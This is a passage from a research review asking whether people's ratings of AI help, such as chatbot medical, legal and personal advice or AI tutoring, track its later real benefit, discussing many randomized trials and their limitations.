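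The experiment measured loneliness and social life but did not test skill. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which is half the conventional threshold for a small effect. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 people were still answering by then. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person. The researchers found no effect on emotional state or on how long people worked.

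Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Some in the fourteen-day group wrote that they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A person can be right to rate an AI's answer highly and still miss out on the conversation it replaced, which a rating of the answer would not capture.

The result needs some caution because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who expected a break to do them good may have answered accordingly. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study leaves out people who would refuse at that price, and they might have had a worse two weeks. Many programmers similarly refused to work without AI in METR's second trial.

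### What people thought of the help

Most of these experiments tell us more about realized benefit than about approval.

| Study | What people reported | Later outcome | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | Evaluations of professors | Results in later courses | Same professors' students, with evaluations recorded by professor |
| Liu and colleagues | How they had used the AI, with no rating of it | Problems solved alone | Yes |
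| Bastani and colleagues | How well they thought they were learning | Test without AI | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Confidence in each diagnosis | Accuracy alone | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Views of the AI, not compared with later skill | Speed and accuracy alone | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Ratings of the assistant and of their own success | Discs held when playing alone | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | No rating of the AI among the main outcomes | Loneliness | Not applicable |

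The Othello experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. After playing alone, people who had previously used the assistant rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.51 in the control group, although the two groups had done about equally well.

Li and colleagues also describe four individual players. One typed little more than "now?" after each move, narrowly won with the assistant's help and strongly agreed that it was easy to use. Alone, this player averaged 24 discs, below the median of 28.5. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted game badly and called the assistant "not helpful", then averaged 36 discs alone, which tied for the best result in the study. The researchers picked these players because they were extreme, so these two cases show that approval and learning can diverge this much, but not how often they do.

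The lung-scan experiment is again a counterexample. When trainees who had used AI later worked alone, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than the control group's did. Help that teaches people something can apparently make them better at judging what they know.

### What a test after ten minutes can miss

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so some of what they measured may be surprise or annoyance, which could pass within the hour. People who have had instant answers for ten minutes may also need a few problems to get used to solving them on their own again, and the three-problem test was too short for that.

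The error could also go the other way. Studies of learning have repeatedly found that harder practice can look worse at first but lead to better results later, so a control group that struggled through the problems might pull further ahead after a week. Even a test that people take alone can mislead about later performance. Students at the Air Force Academy took the introductory course's final exam alone, yet the professors whose students scored higher on it tended to have students who did worse in the courses that followed.

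The longer studies of AI tend to find harm, though most have weaker designs. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI retained less of the material. Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Students who took up AI scored higher on homework but lower on exams taken without aids. The study did not randomize AI use, so its estimate depends on assumptions about how these students' scores would have changed without AI.

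In the best-known case, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. If AI caused the drop, experienced professionals lost some of their skill, which none of the short experiments can show. But Trattner points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The patients might have been different, for instance, or the doctors busier.

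### Whether lost skill matters if the AI stays

One could argue that if AI is always available, only people's scores with it matter, just as few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. People may also be gaining skills that a test of their old ones wouldn't measure. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, engineers reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them less thoroughly, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 37 percent described work that had been beyond their reach. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

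The strength of this argument depends on how often people will have to work without AI. Suppose AI raises a person's score by 20 points on every task where it is available, and having relied on it lowers their score by 6 points on every task where it isn't. The person then comes out ahead on average unless they have to do more than 20/26, or 77 percent, of their tasks without AI. Most office work falls well below that share, so the objection holds there with numbers like these.

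But the calculation treats all tasks as equally important and assumes that the 20 points don't depend on the person's own skill. They may, because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. The lung trainees could do that only because they had some idea of what cancer looks like. Choudhuri makes a similar point about programming, where AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. As AI makes fewer mistakes, there will be less to catch, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot for people who no longer know the work.

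Skills also build on each other. Liu and colleagues accept that people can leave fractions to a machine, but argue that a child who never masters them will struggle to learn algebra. This makes lost practice a bigger problem for students than for adults who learned the basics long ago. The argument doesn't fit their own experiments well, because the participants were adults doing arithmetic they had mostly seen before.

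Some institutions also test people without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site that doesn't restrict AI and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban it and supervise participants in person. The patterns fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it in place of practice. Yao notes that programmers from both groups can produce the same work with AI, so an employer who sees only that work can't tell them apart.

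## Health and legal advice as judged by lay people

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain or an eviction notice usually can't tell whether the answer is right. They can see that it is clear, polite and confident, but to spot an error they would need the knowledge they were asking for. Later events may not help much either. A cough that goes away after a week of following the chatbot's advice might have gone away without it, and a tenant who moves out never learns whether a court would have let them stay. Advice about relationships and careers is just as hard to check, but medicine and law at least have experts who can judge an answer before anyone acts on it.

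Ratings of health and legal advice track its benefit only if people rate accurate answers more highly than inaccurate ones, accurate answers lead to better decisions, and better decisions lead to better outcomes. Any of these links can fail. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells someone with a sudden, severe headache that the cause could be bleeding in the brain and that they should go to a hospital. They might rate that answer lower than a reassuring one. They might think the answer is excellent but still stay at home. Or they might go and learn that it was a migraine, in which case they made the right decision but lost an evening. Most studies test only one of these links.

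### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between ratings and accuracy. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions from the public. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). By their combined scores, 56 percent of the answers were high in accuracy and 44 percent were low. The researchers then picked 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors.

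In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and rated each answer. They judged validity with a yes or no, and they rated everything else from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
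| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People rated accurate AI answers slightly higher than inaccurate ones, so their ratings may carry a little information about accuracy. The difference was about 0.2 (Cohen's d) for both trust and satisfaction, and people still called 87 percent of the inaccurate answers valid. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers, with no statistically significant differences in willingness between the three kinds of answer.

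Shekar and colleagues also emphasize that people rated inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the difference was not significant for validity, trust or satisfaction, and the researchers had not sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy. Some of the doctors' answers were also hasty. One reply to a teenager with headaches after a brain injury began by copying out her question.

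The accuracy labels may also be biased, because the physicians knew they were grading an AI. The researchers later had six other physicians grade AI answers and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the physicians knew an AI had written them. That group also included any answer that one physician called accurate and the other three called "maybe", so we can't assume all 30 were dangerous.

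One of the published examples shows why lay people have difficulty judging medical answers. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might, though this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. Both answers are easy to read, and the AI's sounds suitably cautious. A reader who has never heard of the condition cannot tell that the AI's answer may point them to the wrong treatment.

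People said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, with average scores of 4.58 for accurate AI answers, 4.48 for inaccurate ones and 3.97 for doctors. This may explain some of the preference for AI, although the answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula.

In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They rated their confidence in these guesses at around 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The label made no significant difference to their trust in inaccurate ones.

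### Patients and clinicians rating the same conversations

Participants in those experiments only imagined being ill. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports on people in the United States who wanted to prepare for a real medical appointment. The researchers randomly assigned them either a plain chatbot or one instructed to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect and suggest questions for the clinician. Both chatbots used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people.

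Right after the conversation, patients rated how prepared and satisfied they felt. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study design, separately rated a sample of the conversations for safety, appropriateness, comprehensiveness and how well they fitted the patient.

A developer choosing between the two chatbots by patient satisfaction alone would have picked the one clinicians also favored. Of the patients who used the structured chatbot, 74 percent were satisfied, compared with 62 percent of those who used the plain one. Clinicians judged 67 percent of the structured chatbot's conversations to be comprehensive at every step, compared with 51 percent of the plain chatbot's.

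But across individual conversations, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the patients' ratings and any of the clinicians' ratings. They conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the result supports. The study tested whether any correlation was larger than 0.30, so it could have missed a weaker one. The clinicians also rated more than 90 percent of the conversations as safe throughout. With so few unsafe conversations, the correlation will be low even if patients would notice a dangerous answer. The study does show that a single patient's rating does little to predict how clinicians would judge that conversation, at least for a chatbot that rarely gives bad advice.

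Tan and colleagues, who work at Google, also asked how the appointments went. Two weeks later, 95 people answered a follow-up survey, and 59 of them had seen a clinician. The visit had matched expectations for 78 percent of those who used the structured chatbot and 69 percent of those who used the plain one. The plain chatbot group had only 13 people, so one different answer would have changed its figure by nearly 8 percentage points.

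### What people decided after asking a chatbot

Accurate advice doesn't help someone who misunderstands it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the link between a model's accuracy and its users' decisions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The 1,298 UK participants had to say what the condition might be and what they would do if it happened to them at home. EMJ's *AI Medical Assistants Fail due to User Misinterpretation* describes the second answer as a choice on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

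One group of participants got help from the language model GPT-4o (OpenAI), one from Llama 3 (Meta) and one from Command R+ (Cohere). A control group could use any source, such as a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models to measure their performance without a user. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the scores for each model alone, and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* gives those for the control group.

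| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The models could almost always name a relevant condition, yet people who used them named one less often than people who looked things up for themselves. The models made no real difference to how well people judged what to do, which matters more for a patient's safety.

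Nearly all of the loss in naming the condition happened between the model and the user, but the models themselves were not very good at choosing what to do. Someone who gave the model every detail and copied its recommendation exactly would have been right 56 percent of the time on average, only 13 percentage points more than the control group.

heise also quotes a criticism by Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg. Schmid finds the scores for the models "alone" somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written those queries. A model that gets a complete and well-organized description has an easier job than one that gets a worried person's first message. But a worried person's first message is what a medical chatbot will actually get, so the criticism mostly affects how to describe the 94.9 percent. It doesn't affect the comparison with the control group.

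### Where the right answer got lost

According to heise, the models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73 percent of the logged chats, roughly 22 to 30 percentage points below the original 95 percent. No more than 34.5 percent of users gave a correct condition in their final answer, so at least another 30 points were lost after the model had made a correct suggestion.

Users' omissions caused part of the loss that occurred before the model replied. In one conversation that The Decoder describes, Command R+ missed gallstones because the user had not said where the pain was, which a doctor would have asked. The participants had the full scenario in front of them, but they didn't know which details mattered. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of medical AI usually skip the stage at which patients first put their problem into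 words.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and as a minor headache in another. Bean and colleagues found that answers could change dramatically if a user mentioned that a headache had developed "suddenly", or that someone had just come back from Saudi Arabia. Some of these changes were medically justified, because sudden onset is a warning sign, but the advice still depended on whether a lay person happened to choose the right word.

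The remaining loss came from what users took away from the conversation. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, while users put forward about 1.33, and only around a third of those were correct. Bean, Rocher and colleagues say in a press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), that the models often mixed good and bad information and that users struggled to tell them apart.

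A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each list contained no more than one correct condition, and users kept 1.33 of the 2.2 suggestions at random. They would then have kept the correct one about 60 percent of the time when it was listed. Since it was listed in roughly 70 percent of conversations, about 42 percent of users would have named it, which is more than actually did. The assumptions are crude, but users don't seem to have been able to pick out the good suggestions.

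Standard tests would not have revealed any of this. The researchers compared the models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with the results of people who used the models. heise reports that the models' exam scores were higher than the users' results in 26 of 30 comparisons, and that exam scores above 80 percent sometimes went with user results below 20 percent. Language models simulating patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. Developers who simulate users to estimate benefit may therefore greatly overestimate it.

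The trial's main results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the people whom the chatbots failed to help were pleased with them anyway. Participants were also making decisions about a fictional illness. The Decoder points out that people following a script may communicate differently from people who are really ill. Someone with real chest pain might try harder to describe it, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The Decoder also notes that the researchers used the models without the hidden instructions that a consumer product such as ChatGPT adds.

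### Newer models

All three models came out in 2024 and are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may respond with better questions, so the size of the failure could be quite different today. However, much of the testing of newer models leaves out users, and the trial's main finding was the difficulty users had.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the largest share of acceptable answers and was the most consistent when asked again, but all three models treated some urgent cases as less urgent than they were. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* compared advice from OpenAI's health product on how urgently to seek care with that of physicians, using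 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios.

The result of that test depends on its format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to it, reports that the product rated 51.6 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Five newer models did better when the messages were written as a patient would write them. So a structured test can make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use, though in the trial by Bean and colleagues it made the models look far better. Neither structured tests nor tests with patient-like messages can replace a trial with human participants.

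### Trials with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, studied a setting closer to ordinary care. At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients with an urgent care appointment first chatted with AMIE, a medical AI from Google, which asked about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses. The patients reported high satisfaction. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses in the patients' records and found that AMIE had listed the right one in 90 percent of cases.

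Here the ratings and the later diagnoses came from the same patients, but the safety measures make the two hard to connect. A physician watched every conversation and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient before the satisfaction survey, so any patients who had received wrong information from AMIE may have known it was wrong when they rated AMIE. The clinicians who went on to treat the patients also received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, which may have influenced their own diagnosis. Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether using it made anyone better off.

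*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which 2,069 patients either used a chatbot before seeing a specialist or went straight to the specialist. Patients who used the chatbot on their own rated communication as easier than those who went straight to the specialist (3.99 compared with 3.44), and their consultations were shorter, averaging 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41. Approval and a measured outcome therefore changed together in the same patients. Whether a shorter consultation is good for the patient depends on what the specialist would have done with the extra minute, though it clearly helps other patients who are waiting.

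Some research also follows what patients do after getting advice. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues of people who used an AI symptom checker. The study examined both the care they intended to get and the care they got, and found that the tool made patients less uncertain and promoted more appropriate use of health services. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that research on self-diagnosis and on following a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people said they would do.

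Measuring whether better decisions lead to better health is even harder. A trial in Kenya shows the difficulty, although the AI advised clinicians, not patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities treated 9,691 patients, with or without help from a language model. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

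Treatment failed so rarely that more than 9,000 patients were too few to show whether the AI helped. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom will also recover regardless of what it tells them. To check star ratings against users' health, a developer would need a very large number of users or would have to focus on the few with serious symptoms.

### Legal advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United Kingdom how confident they would feel acting on advice about traffic, planning and property law. The 18 cases were modeled on questions posted online. Each case had one answer from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and one from a lawyer who specialized in the field. Each participant saw nine answers of each kind and rated them from 1 to 9.

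In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants knew who had written each answer. Those who didn't know were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', with average ratings of 7.23 and 6.74. Those who knew gave ChatGPT 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, which was not a significant difference. The gap was smaller mainly because people rated the lawyers' answers higher when they knew that lawyers had written them. In a second experiment, 78 new participants who didn't know the source again preferred ChatGPT's advice, 7.08 to 6.82.

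In a third experiment, 110 participants guessed who had written each answer and did slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for pure guessing.

The reason people preferred ChatGPT's advice is unclear. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, but a readability formula rated them harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument, partly because clients can sue them, while language models often sound overconfident. If people reward confidence, they will give a lawyer a lower rating for being honest about a doubtful case.

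The comparison wasn't entirely natural. The researchers asked for a single short paragraph, which a lawyer would rarely give a client, and they trimmed some of the lawyers' text. The lawyers worked unpaid, and one was also an author of the paper.

More seriously, nobody graded the advice for accuracy. In one case, someone's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT's answer used that name and explained what the section said about obstructing the road. The lawyer instead presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about disobeying traffic orders. In another case, a council had rejected someone's plan for a colored metal fence. ChatGPT advised the person to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its color or material,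 unless the property is a listed building or stands in a protected area.

Anyone who followed ChatGPT's advice in the second case might have given up a fence they were entitled to build, and would probably never have found out. The published cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the lawyers could be wrong too. Schneiders and colleagues also cite research on tax law by Nay and colleagues, who found that language models were highly accurate when given the right legal texts and prompted carefully, but still fell short of expert tax lawyers. That research did not ask lay people to rate the models' answers.

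In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer suing an airline for an injured client relied on cases that a language model had made up, and the court rebuked the lawyer for wasting its time. The lawyer had the means to look the cases up, but people representing themselves may not know where to look or that they need to. Incidents like this come to light because a judge or the opposing side catches the error, so they are weak evidence of how often highly rated advice causes people to lose a case.

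*Objection Overruled!* does not link ratings to accuracy or legal outcomes. To do so, researchers would have to record what people thought of the advice when they got it, have lawyers grade it without knowing its source, and then follow each dispute to its end. In an earlier survey cited by Schneiders and colleagues, 45 percent of people said they were likely to ask a language model for legal advice, so participants should not be hard to find.

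### Why findings about separate links don't add up

| Study | What people reported | What it was compared with | Same people? | Link tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Validity, trust, satisfaction, willingness to follow | Physicians' judgment of the answers | No, physicians graded the answers | Rating to accuracy |
| Tan and colleagues | Satisfaction and feeling prepared | Clinicians' ratings of the same conversations | No, but the same conversations | Rating to accuracy and quality |
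| Bean and colleagues | No rating among the main results | Condition named and action chosen | Not applicable | Accuracy to decision |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Satisfaction | Diagnosis in the records after eight weeks | Yes | Rating to accuracy, without a control group |
| *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* | No patient rating among the main results | Treatment failure within 14 days | Not applicable | AI help for clinicians to outcome |
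| Schneiders and colleagues | Confidence in acting on the advice | Nothing | Not applicable | None |

It would be convenient to join these results together. If people give somewhat higher ratings to accurate advice, and accurate advice is somewhat better for them, it seems that ratings must be at least weakly related to benefit. But this doesn't follow. If ratings and accuracy have a correlation of a, and accuracy and outcomes have a correlation of b, then the correlation between ratings and outcomes can lie anywhere in this range:

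ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If ratings correlate with accuracy at 0.5, which is higher than any of these studies suggests, and accuracy correlates with outcomes at 0.5, then the correlation between ratings and outcomes can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if accuracy were the only thing connecting them. But a rating can also reflect things that affect the outcome in other ways. In medicine, for example, reassurance makes an answer more pleasant to read, but it may also keep someone at home who should have gone to a hospital.

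## Personal advice followed up after two to three weeks

Experts cannot grade advice on whether to leave a job or how to make up with a brother, so researchers who want to know whether it helped have to go back to the people who received it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, did this in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three quarters of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. Yet their well-being ended up no better than that of people who had chatted with it about a hobby.

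### One conversation and one follow-up

The trial had 2,302 participants, who broadly matched the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping, to help them settle on a problem. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation.

In eight of the groups, GPT-4o discussed the problem. These groups covered every combination of three choices: whether GPT-4o had detailed safety rules, whether it was told to suggest concrete steps, and whether it had personal details such as the participant's questionnaire answers. The ninth, a control group of about 250 people, talked about a hobby or interest.

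| When | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Mood and well-being |
| Right after it | Mood and well-being again, ratings of the conversation, and whether they intended to follow the advice |
| Two to three weeks later | Mood and well-being again, whether they had followed the advice, and whether the advice they followed had made them feel better |

About 95 percent of participants returned for the follow-up, and dropout rates were similar across groups. The same people therefore provided the immediate ratings, the reports of what they did, and the well-being scores. The last question in the table asks for hindsight feedback.

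To measure well-being, the researchers combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, sleep, work, social life and physical symptoms into one score. They then looked at how much each person's score had changed since before the conversation.

### Following advice without feeling better

In the advice groups, 75.6 percent of people said two to three weeks later that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group. Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share who said so from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, while the safety rules and the instructions to suggest concrete steps made no reliable difference. People were about as likely to follow advice that was consequential or hard to reverse as advice that wasn't. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had followed the advice.

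Right after the conversation, well-being in the advice groups was 0.09 lower than in the hobby group, relative to each group's starting level. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so even the top of that interval is a fifth of the 0.2 standard deviations conventionally called a small effect. This is good evidence that advice had no sizable average advantage over talking about hobbies, at least on this measure.

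Luettgau and colleagues describe the early difference as a temporary reduction in well-being. But the comparison group had just spent 20 minutes on something they enjoy, which had lifted their mood, so the difference doesn't establish that people felt worse after discussing their problem than before. Talking about a bad boss may be less pleasant than talking about gardening, however good the advice, so mood right after a conversation can also make useful advice look worse than it is.

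By the follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among people who followed the advice than among those who didn't. This isn't good evidence that the advice worked, because the hobby group showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.17. The trial randomized the advice, but people chose whether to follow it, and those who did may have been more motivated to change their lives in the first place. Some may also have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

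The number of people who follow advice would be a poor measure of its benefit even if following it helped. Suppose following advice caused the whole gain of 0.11. In the advice groups, 16 more people per 100 followed advice than in the hobby group, which would raise average well-being by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02. A developer who counted how many people acted on the advice would see a large advantage even though well-being had barely changed.

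Among the eight versions of the advice, though, people whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than that of people whose chatbot lacked them. They still did no better than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues therefore think personal details probably offset a negative effect of discussing problems rather than adding a real benefit.

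### What the immediate ratings predicted

Participants rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and whether they intended to follow it. Intention was the best predictor of whether they later reported following it. Each extra point of intention was associated with nearly twice the odds of following the advice. For someone with a 75 percent chance of following it, one more point would mean a chance of about 85 percent. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

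The other ratings, including how valuable people thought the advice was, added nothing clear when all the ratings were in one statistical model. They could still be useful on their own. People who find advice valuable will usually intend to follow it, so the value rating may add little once the model includes intention.

Luettgau and colleagues' trial collected immediate approval and a later outcome from the same people, which few studies do. However, the published results connect approval only with behavior, and don't show whether people who rated the advice highly had better well-being two to three weeks later. Intention predicted following the advice, and following it went with higher well-being, but these two links can't substitute for the missing comparison because the second was at least as strong for advice about hobbies.

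The hindsight feedback did not make the advice look better than the well-being questionnaires did. The advice groups and the hobby group gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. In both cases, people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But someone who has found a new board game and someone who is sleeping through the night for the first time in a year might both answer 4, although the second has gained much more.

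### What the well-being score could miss

A 90-item well-being score is a poor measure of whether someone's specific problem went away. If the advice cured a person's insomnia, a few items about sleep and tiredness would improve, but most of the others might hardly change. The score was also very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between any two of the three measurements, so people who started out with high well-being mostly still had it weeks later. During the first session, participants in the advice groups rated how severe their problem was. Asking them to rate it again at the follow-up would have been a more direct test.

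Some advice also takes longer than three weeks to help. Participants who talked about careers followed advice less often than those who talked about health (65 compared with 73 percent), perhaps because it takes longer to change jobs than to start going to bed earlier. Participants' reports that they followed advice are also unverified, and a person who took one walk may count that as having followed advice to exercise.

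An average can hide people who got much worse. To check for this, the researchers used short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Around 6 to 8 percent of participants got noticeably worse, with similar rates in every group. This is reassuring about a single conversation with members of the general public, but it is only weak evidence about people in crisis or people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

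Participants also had more protection than ordinary users of GPT-4o. A second model checked each reply before they saw it, and GPT-4o replaced any that were flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09 percent of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 participants. These figures exclude any harmful replies the filter missed, and the experts who labeled its training examples often disagreed about what was harmful. The trial can't show what happens to people who follow bad advice, because the researchers tried to keep it from reaching anyone.

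### Repeated conversations

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful and competent people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than whether it had personal information about them did. A developer who compares ratings from new and returning users may therefore partly be measuring familiarity.

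*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which some kinds of approval faded. In the trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more personal for some participants and colder and more formal for others. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was.

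In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. Users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and measures of the same people's mental and social health showed no discernible benefit from the month of use.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot in the long run. The warm versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, but their lead in engagement didn't correspond to any measured difference in health.

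In the longest of these trials, which lasted a year, researchers randomly gave 400 people in the United States either access to a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). All belonged to racial or ethnic minority groups and were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. By the end, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a depression scale from 0 to 27 (−1.05 to 0.59). The two groups had similar numbers of emergency visits and slept about the same amount. The chatbot also did not reduce the share of people with moderate to severe symptoms (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*).

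People who used the chatbot more tended to sleep longer but also to be more anxious. Yesil points out that anxious people may have used it more often, or that its answers may have made users more anxious. Heavy use is therefore not a sign of benefit here, just as it is not for recommender systems.

The trial directory Veeva lists what appears to be the same study. In the listing, participants rated answers from a chatbot called Rosie with a thumbs up or thumbs down. If they are the same study, the researchers could compare each person's ratings with her anxiety a year later, which would test approval against benefit much more directly than most studies so far.

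### Choosing a control group

Other chatbot trials report clear benefits, perhaps partly because they compared chatbot users with people on a waitlist. *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) describes large improvements in new mothers within six weeks, compared with a waitlist. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which symptoms fell more among chatbot users than among people on a waitlist. People on a waitlist know that they aren't getting help yet, so the difference includes the effects of attention and of expecting to improve. Both trials were also about treating symptoms, and the participants in the Heinz trial were already unwell or at elevated risk, so they had more room to improve than the general public.

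In a small pilot, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, anxiety among 15 chatbot users fell by a statistically significant 2.0 points over three months. In the control group, 13 people in a book club, it fell by 1.5 points. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but without the control group, the chatbot would seem to have worked.

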